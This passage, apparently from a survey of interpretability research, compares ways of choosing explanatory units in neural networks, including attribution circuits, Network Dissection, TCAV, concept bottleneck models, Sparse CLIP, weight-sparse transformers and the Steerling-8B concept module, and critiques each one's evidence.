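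Across three networks and ten classes, the number of concepts peaked at around 20 roughly a third of the way through the network and fell to two near the output, usually the object and its background. These numbers depend partly on the method's settings. The method starts with 25 clusters per layer and discards small ones, so it could not have found more than 25 concepts in any layer. Mapping every layer took 36 hours per class on average. At that rate, all 1,000 classes of the usual image dataset would take about four years on a single graphics processor.

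For vision transformers, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) proposes a method that takes seconds per image. It uses sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer, and averages each feature's activation over all the patches of the image. It keeps the few features in the last layer that most affect the class score, then the features one layer earlier that most affect the score through those, and so on back to the first layer. For an earlier feature u and a later feature d, the estimate is:

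importance = (change in score per unit of d) × (change in d per unit of u) × (u − its usual value)

If the score rises by 0.5 per unit of d, d rises by 0.4 per unit of u, and u is 3 above its median, the connection gets 0.5 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.6.

For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit began with features for green. Features for round shapes appeared in layer 6, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. A "freight car" circuit included a feature for graffiti. Switching off features for misleading cues like this one made the network better at telling real examples of a class from images that contained only the cue, and lowered overall accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

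The researchers tested circuits on 1,500 images. They kept only the circuit's units, measured how much of the class score remained, and averaged the result over circuits of different sizes.

| Share of the score kept | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit of features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Circuit of neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

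The "neurons" in this comparison appear to be the individual numbers in the residual stream, not the feed-forward neurons that Cammarata studies, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks.

A circuit can also preserve the output while describing the steps in between incorrectly. To check the steps, the researchers switched off a circuit's features at one layer and measured how much the activations of its later features fell. The average drop was about 54%, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. So the connections are real, but the evidence for them is weaker than the 94% suggests.

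The method is simple partly because it skips the attention and feed-forward steps, so it can show that one feature affects another but not how. It also averages over patches, which discards position. The Granny Smith circuit contains "green" and "round" but doesn't require the green thing and the round thing to be in the same place, whereas the car circuit in InceptionV1 shows exactly where the windows and wheels have to be.

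### Finding circuits without interventions

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid both interventions and gradients. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model on many inputs, records the activations, and uses regression to predict each later unit from the earlier ones:

loss = squared prediction error + λ × total size of the coefficients

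The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, and the connections that remain make up the circuit. The method needs no backward pass through the model.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks, most of them using small transformers whose true circuits are known. On average, it got 3.16 connections wrong and took 16 seconds, while the best gradient-based method got 2.98 wrong and took 49 seconds. On Gemma-2-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select features for a classification task, compared with 908 seconds for a method that uses interventions. But that test covered only one layer, and they traced features through several layers only in GPT-2 small.

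Methods that rely on observation may link features that occur together without affecting each other. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues consider this link spurious and think the two ideas probably just appeared together often in the training text. CircuitLasso may therefore be most useful for narrowing millions of possible connections down to a few that researchers can test by intervening.

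### Does the type of attention matter more than size?

Researchers often assume that circuits become more spread out as models grow. Venkatesh tested this in six language models from two families. In the Pythia models, every attention head computes its own "values", the information it brings from other positions. In the Qwen2.5 models, several heads share one set of values to save memory, an arrangement called grouped-query attention.

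The study covered three tasks: working out who received the mango, continuing a repeated sequence (after seeing A B earlier, the model should follow the next A with B), and recalling facts. For each task, Venkatesh disabled attention heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to cut the model's performance by 80%.

| Heads disabled | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
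|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the mango | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated sequences | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts known to the whole family | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts known to that model | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest Pythia model couldn't do the repeated-sequence task, so its figure for that task means little. In every other comparison, the Qwen models needed fewer ablations, while size had no consistent effect. Venkatesh concludes that attention type is a better predictor of how concentrated a circuit is than parameter count. Since most leading models now use grouped-query attention or something similar, they might be easier to study than people expect.

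Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The study tested six models but compared types of attention across only two families, so any other difference between Pythia and Qwen could explain the result. The prompts for factual recall also differed in format. A fair test would train models that differ only in their type of attention.

Counting ablations also makes Qwen's circuits look more concentrated, because each ablation disables a set of values shared by several heads, six in the 1.5B model and seven in the other two. The six ablations that Qwen2.5-7B needed for repeated sequences may have affected as many as 42 heads, more than the 28 in the Pythia model of similar size. For the mango task, one ablation in Qwen affects six or seven heads, while Pythia needed between two and five. When counted by heads affected, Qwen's circuits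 are clearly more concentrated only for factual recall, and even there Pythia-6.9B needed just four ablations on the facts it knew itself.

In the two larger Qwen models, the critical values for both the mango task and factual recall were in the first layer. Every later layer builds on that one, so damage there could ruin almost any task. Venkatesh disabled heads in other layers as a control and found no such damage, which shows that the first layer is important but not that it contains a circuit for recalling facts. Testing whether the same ablation also destroys unrelated abilities would help.

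Venkatesh also describes a sudden change in factual recall between the 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen models, but gives the smaller model's figure as eight ablations in the text and one in the table. The study gives a reason to doubt that circuits always spread out as models grow. But its largest model is about one four-hundredth the size of Kimi K3, and it doesn't show that grouped-query attention makes circuits easier to understand.

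### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The examples therefore show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

Some failures come from the transcoder's errors. Its average reconstruction error was 21.7% for Haiku, with 30 million features, and 11.5% for the smaller 18-layer model, with 10 million. Without the error terms, the smaller model's replacement produced the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts. An error term affects later features, but nobody can label it or trace it further back. When a user scrambled the spelling in a request to Haiku for malicious code, almost every node on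 the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.

The graphs also treat attention as given. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature for text following "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right date, because that depended on where the model attended. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless for many prompts of this kind.

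The graphs normally show only active features, but inactive ones can matter too. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why Haiku made something up about an unfamiliar person, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were off. The team found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

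Even when a graph looks sensible, the replacement model may reach the answer by a different route from the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than single steps. The interventions in the published examples are also fairly lenient tests, because researchers usually change several features at once, at whichever layer has the largest effect, and check only the general direction of the result.

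People then have to make the graph readable. Pruning usually leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, and pruning harder discards more of the explanation. For one prompt, the team's completeness score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. They also tried to group features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed, so they grouped the features by hand. Their group for Michael Jordan included a feature that responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to him. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups before running interventions so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results, but another researcher might still have grouped the features differently.

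Larger dictionaries may make the grouping harder. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", looked for a feature active on all of them, and found none. This is because transcoders split features, as sparse autoencoders do, and larger ones seem to split them further. Ameisen and colleagues often found that their features weren't at the level of abstraction they cared about, so they had to supply the broader concepts themselves.

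## The view that human-recognisable parts and concepts should set the unit

Researchers can start with human concepts instead of adding them at the end. On this view, an explanation is for a person, so it should use terms that person already knows, whatever parts the network has.

*Middle-Level Features for the Explanation of Classification Systems by Sparse Dictionary Methods* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a photograph that a classifier labels "fox". With a heat map, the user has to work out what the important pixels belong to. Showing the user a typical fox that the photograph resembles is no better, because the user still has to find the matching parts. If the explanation names the tail, nose and ears, the user doesn't have to do either.

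Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe interpretation as translating a network's activations into human concepts, and accept that any translation will miss some of what the network does. This is a more modest aim than finding the network's true units, but the human terms still have to fit the network.

### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

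In *Network Dissection*, the human terms are labels for neurons. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, combined several image collections into one called Broden, which marks where 1,197 concepts appear, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. They labelled each neuron as follows:

1. Run the images through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
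2. Set a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its image, and mark the area above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked area with the area of each concept, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that belongs to both divided by the area that belongs to at least one.
5. Give the neuron the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

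The areas are totals over many images. Here is an invented example with two photographs, measured in small squares:

| | Neuron active | Dog | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 40 | 100 | 30 | 110 |
| Photograph 2 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 150 | 30 | 180 |

The IoU is 30/180, or about 0.17. This is about four times the threshold for a dog detector, even though half of the neuron's active area isn't dog and the neuron misses four-fifths of the dog area. The word "detector" therefore overstates how well the neuron picks out dogs. Zhou and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the counts are more useful for comparing networks than for judging one neuron.

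The activation threshold also affects the label. Two neurons that had matched paintings and horses both matched "brown" when the researchers lowered the threshold enough. Cammarata's counts of meanings similarly depend on weak activations.

Human raters checked the labels for AlexNet, an early image classifier. In the last convolutional layer, 71% of their votes favoured the automatic labels, compared with 91% for labels people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

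Zhou and colleagues also tested whether neurons match human concepts better than arbitrary directions do. They randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit mixed all 256 neurons. The rotation loses no information, and after the later layers were retrained, the network was about as accurate with it (51.7%) as without it (51.9%). But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that neurons in this network match human concepts better than random directions do, which also supports the single-neuron view. It doesn't show that neurons are the best directions available, because the researchers didn't compare them with learned directions. Later benchmarks similarly compare sparse autoencoder features with annotated concepts.

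The concepts that neurons detected changed with depth. AlexNet's first layer had 36 colour detectors and 2 object detectors, while its last convolutional layer had 12 colour detectors and 114 object detectors. Deeper architectures also had detectors for more concepts, with ResNet having the most and AlexNet the fewest, although this count favours networks with more neurons.

Tripling the last convolutional layer to 768 neurons produced detectors for many more concepts at about the same accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few more. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have reached its limit, or that recognising scenes doesn't require more concepts. Some of the extra neurons may also have detected things that weren't in Broden.

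The number and kind of detectors also depended on how a network was trained. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, probably because a scene contains many objects. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and one that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, reduced the number of detectors even though accuracy rose slightly, so a more accurate network is not necessarily easier to match with human concepts.

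### Fitting a direction to a concept

A concept may be spread over many neurons. Kim and colleagues' method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), lets the user define a concept with example images and then looks for a matching direction:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and some random images. Around 30 examples of the concept can be enough.
2. Record the activations of one layer for both sets.
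3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how quickly the "zebra" score changes as the activations move in that direction.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises. This is the TCAV score.

As a formula, the fourth step is:

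sensitivity = gradient of the zebra score · concept vector

In a layer with two neurons, the concept vector might be (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with gradient (2, −1) then has sensitivity 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and one with gradient (−1, 0.5) has sensitivity −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. The TCAV score is the fraction of photographs with positive sensitivity, so if 80 of 100 photographs have positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8.

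Even a random set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In tests on GoogLeNet and a successor, red mattered for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra", although the networks had no class for either concept.

The examples can bring in unintended associations. When Kim and colleagues fitted a vector to pictures of chief executives and used it to sort images of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest. That could be a useful discovery about bias, but it also means the vector may not represent exactly what the user intended.

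The TCAV score ignores the size of an effect, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), this all-or-nothing counting can also make the score vary a lot, and the variation doesn't always disappear with more data. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes two other ways to represent the concept itself. One subtracts the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images. The other fits a region with a curved boundary, which may suit people who think that concepts form curved surfaces.

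Researchers still use concept vectors but no longer have to collect every example by hand. *ConEx* (2026) discovers concepts automatically, then fits vectors to them. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses one model to score how well each image matches each concept, then fits directions in the residual stream of another model.

A high TCAV score shows that small moves in the concept's direction tend to raise the class score. It doesn't show that the network represents the concept as a single thing, because a linear classifier can combine many unrelated neurons into one direction. Concept bottleneck models avoid this problem by building the named concepts into the network during training.

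### Passing relevance to parts of the input

Apicella, Prevete and colleagues at the University of Naples take their units from the input images instead of the network. Their sparse-dictionary method learned a set of parts from small images of digits and clothes. For each image, it searched for a few parts that resembled the image when added together and also led the classifier to give its answer with high confidence. Repeating the search for a different class allowed the two sets of parts to be compared. The parts that explained "jumper" included long sleeves, for example, while those for "t-shirt" included short ones.

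This method used only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it could find parts that would persuade the classifier without showing which ones it had relied on. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2020), in *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features*, therefore traced relevance through the classifier itself. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*, extended the idea to autoencoders, which encode an image as a short list of numbers and then decode the list to rebuild the image. With segmentation, the procedure is as follows:

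1. Divide the photograph into regions, and represent it as a list with a 1 for each region.
2. Build a decoder whose weights are the pixels of the regions, so that a list of ones reproduces the photograph.
3. Connect the decoder's output to the classifier's input. The combined network takes a list of regions and gives the same answer as the classifier.
4. Propagate the class score backwards, as in concept relevance propagation, but continue past the pixels to the regions.

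Suppose the "labrador" score is 10, and the pixels of the head receive 7 points in total, those of the body 2 and those of the grass 1. Each pixel belongs to only one region, so the regions receive the same totals. This simple version of the method essentially adds up a heat map region by region. The result is easier to read but contains no new information about the network.

An autoencoder's numbers may represent properties that a region can't. The researchers trained one to describe photographs of faces with ten numbers, and added the decoder's error back to its output so that the classifier still received the original photograph. They then explained a classifier that labelled faces as male or female. Changing the two most relevant numbers seemed to alter the length and style of the hair. A heat map could have highlighted the hair, but it couldn't have shown that its length mattered.

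Regions can also form a hierarchy. The segmentation algorithm divides the photograph at three levels of detail, and each large region consists of whole smaller ones. The decoder has a layer for each level, so relevance passes from the smallest regions to the largest. The user starts with the most relevant large region, then moves to the most relevant region inside it, and so on. When the classifier VGG16 mistook a dog in a wig for a poodle, these steps led the user to the wig. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in terms of Hierarchically organised Middle Level Features*, also tried hierarchies on photographs of birds and cars.

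The researchers evaluated the rankings by replacing regions with random noise, most relevant first, and averaging the drop in the class's probability over all the steps. If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.5 and then 0.2, the drops are 0, 0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.37. Removing a less important region first might give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, for an average drop of 0.27. They compared their method with LIME, which scores regions by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the photograph.

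| Average drop in probability | 100 photographs from STL-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) | 50 photographs of faces |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| Regions at one level | 0.598 | 0.571 |
| Regions in a hierarchy | 0.732 | 0.661 |

The hierarchy did best on both sets, but I would not read much into the gap with LIME.

Replacing enough regions of any photograph with noise, in any order, should make it unrecognisable, so scores near zero may reflect the test's settings more than LIME's ranking. Apicella and colleagues themselves call the two methods' performance comparable.

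The evaluation also measures only what matters to the classifier. It didn't test whether people recognised the parts or found the explanations useful, which is a serious omission for a view based on what people understand. The earlier sparse-dictionary paper acknowledges that there is no standard way to tell whether a part is understandable, and that the answer may differ from person to person.

The researchers see an advantage in using parts that don't come from the classifier, because an explanation in the classifier's own terms could be circular. The disadvantage is that these middle-level explanations don't describe the state of a middle layer. For example, finding an ear in the photograph is no evidence that the network has a unit for ears.

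### When the list runs out

A model trained on hundreds of millions of images might learn many more concepts than a list of 1,197 includes. Zhou and colleagues note that their method would miss a neuron for the corner of a room, and might miss one for the leg of a wooden stool.

An unsuitable list of concepts can also produce wrong labels. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) used annotated images of everyday scenes to study a bird species classifier. The concepts that best matched its neurons' strongest activations included "pool table" and "car".

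Their alternative lets the user enter any list of concepts. A segmentation model outlines these in the images, and a search finds the combination, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", that best overlaps with the neuron's activity. With a list suited to birds, the average IoU for the strongest activations rose from 0.052 to 0.077. That is still low, but 100 participants rated the new concepts much more relevant to the task (4.30 out of 5, compared with 1.51).

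The labels still depend partly on who or what draws the outlines. For a scene classifier, La Rosa and Gilpin compared human outlines with automatic ones, using the same list of concepts. The two versions shared only 56% of their labels for the strongest activations. In one case, the human outlines led to "CD player" and the automatic ones to "video player".

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to invent the labels. In each round, the model is given the labels already tried for a neuron and their scores, and proposes a new one. An image generator then makes five pictures of it, and the label's score is the neuron's average activation on them. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader label that summarises the best three. For one neuron, the labels went from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

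The researchers tested 100 neurons in each of several networks, including the vision transformer DINOv3. For 25% of neurons, the winning label wasn't among the method's 1,000 starting class names. About 95% of the time, a generated picture of the label activated the neuron more than a comparison image did. The figure for the best older method was 84%.

That test favours LINE, which chooses labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the neuron. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also measured, on real images, the correlation between a neuron's activation and how well each image matched the label, as scored by another model. LINE's average correlation was only about 0.05, though this was the highest of the four methods compared. Errors in the other model's scores could explain part of the low figure. Even so, a label that describes what activates a neuron most strongly may predict very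 little about its activity on ordinary images.

LINE can also identify one meaning of a polysemantic neuron and miss the rest. It needs an image generator that can depict the subject, which may not exist for medical scans. The number of pictures it needs is another obstacle. Five pictures for each of eleven proposals make 55 per neuron, or about 150 million for a layer with as many neurons as one in Kimi K3.

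Open-ended labels can be applied to units other than neurons. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses models that process both images and text to label convolutional network channels and sparse autoencoder features from CLIP. Someone could therefore accept features as the network's units and still want them labelled with human concepts.

### Properties without a name

A longer list doesn't help if people have no word for what a unit detects. Zhou and colleagues found a GoogLeNet neuron that responded to jets and to white ellipsoids. The label "aeroplane" would be wrong for the ellipsoids, and a list of objects has no entry for the shape that jets and ellipsoids share. The V shape in the cat-and-car neuron was similarly easy to miss.

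Defenders of human concepts can reply that the list of concepts can always be extended. La Rosa and Gilpin found a neuron that their method had labelled with words such as "trade name" and "brand name", although it seemed to respond to shop windows. When they added the missing concepts, the overlap improved. Users can't impose a label by adding a concept, because the search won't select one that fits worse than the old ones. TCAV needs only a set of example images, not a word. But both methods require someone to notice the property first, and sparse autoencoders don't.

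A better reply is that many users don't need a complete list. A doctor who wants to know whether a model relies on a particular sign of disease can test that concept without knowing what else the model represents. When Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that diagnoses diabetic eye disease, the method provided insight where the model conflicted with a specialist's knowledge. This reply works for questions people already know to ask, but not for an open-ended search for dangerous behaviour.

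Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), the last of whom was also lead author of the TCAV paper, go further in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that people and machines have different concepts, so people should invent new words for the machines' concepts. Under this proposal, people must still be able to understand the unit, but they need not already recognise it. The unit would then depend partly on the network. So far, the paper has demonstrated new words that control the length and variety of a language model's responses. People already had words for both, so the paper has not yet shown the harder task of learning a concept that only the machine has.

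## The view that networks should be trained to have readable middle layers

One way to narrow the gap between human concepts and a network's is to teach people the network's concepts. Another is to train the network to use human concepts, or at least fewer and clearer units of its own. On this view, developers should design readable units into a network instead of searching for them after training.

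*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed version of the argument. Ordinary training rewards a network only for its predictions, so nothing makes its layers easy to read. A classifier fitted to the activations afterwards can show that a concept is present, but not that the network uses it. Covering part of an input to see what changes can also mislead, because a network that was not trained on covered inputs may respond to the cover itself. Two equally accurate networks can work differently inside, and explanations of the same prediction can then contradict each other. Fixing the list of concepts before training at least ensures that every network trained this way has the same list.

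The obvious worry is that a network with less freedom will be less accurate.

### Early designs for image classifiers

In 2018, Quanshi Zhang, Ying Nian Wu and Song-Chun Zhu developed an interpretable convolutional network. In an ordinary network, a filter in a late layer may respond to a dog's ear in one photograph and a paw in another. Their network adds a loss that pushes each filter to respond to only one part of one class of object, and it doesn't need the parts to be labelled in the training photographs.

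The loss compares a filter's grid of activations with a set of templates. For a 14 × 14 grid, there are 196 templates with a peak at one position, plus one that is low everywhere. The filter should match a peaked template on photographs of its own class and the low one on all others:

loss = −(mutual information between activation grids and templates)

Mutual information is high when each grid clearly matches one template and grids from different photographs match different templates. If a filter responds to both ears and paws in one photograph, its grid has two peaks and matches no template well.

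These networks were usually more accurate than ordinary ones at telling several kinds of animal apart, and slightly less accurate at recognising a single kind. The constraint would probably suit a classifier with 1,000 classes less well, because it ties each filter to one class, whereas in GoogLeNet many classes share middle-layer channels such as those for eyes.

Zhang and his colleagues also built an explainer network, which leaves the original classifier unchanged and so doesn't reduce its accuracy. The explainer passes a middle layer's activations through part filters and then rebuilds them, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Part filters can't capture everything, so a second track of ordinary filters carries the rest, and the loss penalizes use of that track. When the classifier ran on the rebuilt activations, its error rate on several animal classes rose by roughly a percentage point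 or less.

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use concepts that people choose. The network predicts the concepts first, then predicts the label from the concepts alone:

photograph → concepts → label

In a network that identifies birds, the concepts might include wing colour and beak shape. Someone who notices that the network has misjudged the beak shape can correct it and see whether the predicted class changes. The drawback is that the training photographs need concept labels as well as class labels.

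An ordinary network classified birds from 200 species with 82.5% accuracy. A bottleneck model reached 80.1% when Koh's team trained both stages together, but only 76.0% when they trained the second stage separately on the true concepts. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network.

Part of the difference between 80.1% and 76.0% may come from leakage, in which a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't cover. If both stages are trained together, the first could learn to give "hooked beak" a value of 0.6 for one species and 0.7 for another, and the second could use those values to tell the species apart. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its label would be true but incomplete, so someone auditing the model for bias would miss the gender information.

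### A sparse version of CLIP

These early networks and their lists of concepts were small. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) worked at a larger scale and let the network learn its own features. They trained CLIP from scratch on 2.2 billion images with captions, changing only its last step, which turns an image or a caption into a list of numbers used to match images with captions. They lengthened this list from 768 numbers to 55,296 and set negative numbers to zero. On average, about 365 of the numbers (0.66%) are then nonzero.

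In small trial runs, lengthening the list improved accuracy only if negative numbers were also set to zero. Setting them to zero without lengthening the list made accuracy worse. The standard methods from sparse autoencoders, penalizing total strength or keeping only the K largest values, also did worse here. Qin and colleagues think this is because these methods cut the number of active features from the start of training, before the network has learned much.

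| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Six general classification tests, average | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Six fine-grained classification tests, average | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| ImageNet alone | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| Finding the right image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| Finding the right caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% |

Sparsity therefore didn't reduce average performance in classification, but it did make the model worse at matching images with captions. Captions often mention several things, and Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject. The longer list also adds 14% to the parameters of the image half of the model, and they don't know whether the gains come from sparsity or from the extra parameters.

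Most of the features respond to both images and text, which makes them easy to name. The researchers ran 98,619 words through the model and looked at which ones activated each feature most. They also watched features form during training. One feature responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling and finally to David Beckham, so a label from early in training would have been wrong by the end.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the team connected the sparse model to a language model that describes images. Suppressing the features for "dog" and strengthening those for "cat" made the language model describe a dog as a cat. But strengthening more than one or two features increasingly led to garbled answers.

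Only the final step of Sparse CLIP is readable. The layers that turn pixels into a concept such as "dog" are ordinary transformer layers, so explaining them still requires the methods that training for readability was meant to replace.

### Removing most of the connections

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers apply the constraint to the whole network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

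The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

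The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron is positive for both single and double opening marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there. That value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.15, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so the circuit can tell them apart. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the circuit misses the nesting. The researchers predicted that the model would make this mistake on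 long lists, and it did, even with the whole network running. Because the prediction covered inputs outside the original task, its success is much better evidence for their explanation than a plausible label would be. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

However, the team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation covers only a few of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, tries to explain more of the network by interpreting weights one at a time. It finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, unlike the weights of ordinary models.

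Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made it more capable and easier to read. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

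### Steerling and its concept module

Madsen and colleagues claim that a less ambitious kind of readability requires a far smaller sacrifice. They trained Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on 1.35 trillion tokens. They work at Guide Labs, which offers the model through a product called Clarity, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability requires little sacrifice.

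To build a list of concepts, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages of text, then clustered and merged the tags into about 33,600 concepts. The team added short lists of its own for tone and a few other properties. This brought the total to 33,732, about 28 times as many as in the list used in *Network Dissection*. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus.

The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the step that scores possible tokens. It splits the transformer's final state into three parts:

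state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known part adds up the directions of the named concepts, each multiplied by its strength. The unknown part does the same for about 101,000 features that the model is free to choose. The residual is whatever remains. Because the scoring step is linear, each part adds a definite amount to a token's score. In an invented example, the score for "labrador" might break down like this:

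| Part of the state | Points |
|---|---|
| Known concept: dog breeds | 3 |
| Known concept: informal tone | 1 |
| Unknown concepts | 5 |
| Residual | 1 |
| Total | 10 |

Training combines the usual language-modelling loss with three others. The first trains the model to detect the concepts in a passage, the second trains the unknown part to reconstruct what the known part misses, and the third discourages the two parts from overlapping. The module also drops the residual at random so the model can't depend on it too heavily. To limit leakage, the known part often uses the true labels instead of the model's own predictions, though this stops before training ends.

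Steerling-8B is a diffusion model trained to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. This addresses the problem of covered inputs, because the model learns during training to treat masks as missing information.

The team uses four metrics for interpretability:

| Metric | What it measures | Steerling-8B before instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | errors in predicting a passage's concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 |
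| Concept independence loss | overlap between the known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | share of a token's score from known and unknown concepts together | 88% |
| Known concept alignment | how well the tokens that a concept promotes fit its name, from 1 to 5 | 3.77 |

### Scaling laws for readable models

To find out how the cost changes with size, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without the module, including both diffusion models and ordinary next-token models. They fitted the loss with a standard formula, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

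loss = L∞ + a/P^α + b/D^β

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The fit for diffusion models with the module predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. All four interpretability metrics improved with compute in the smaller models. At eight billion parameters, concept contribution (88% against a predicted 92%) and alignment (3.77 against a predicted 3.87) were slightly worse than the trend predicted, while independence was better.

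The paper describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the smaller models with the module cover only a factor of 31, from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B is a useful test of the trend, but it is a single model that used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these, with no models in between.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. The module does burden larger models less, since its share of the parameters falls from about 89% in the smallest network to 4% in Steerling-8B. But the large handicap on the smallest models also makes the trend look better than it otherwise would. The most direct test would be to compare Steerling-8B with an ordinary eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, but the paper compares it with other developers' models instead.

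Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. This is a respectable result, because those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks and LLaMA3 8B, already an old model by 2026, averaged 55.4%.

### Routes around the named concepts

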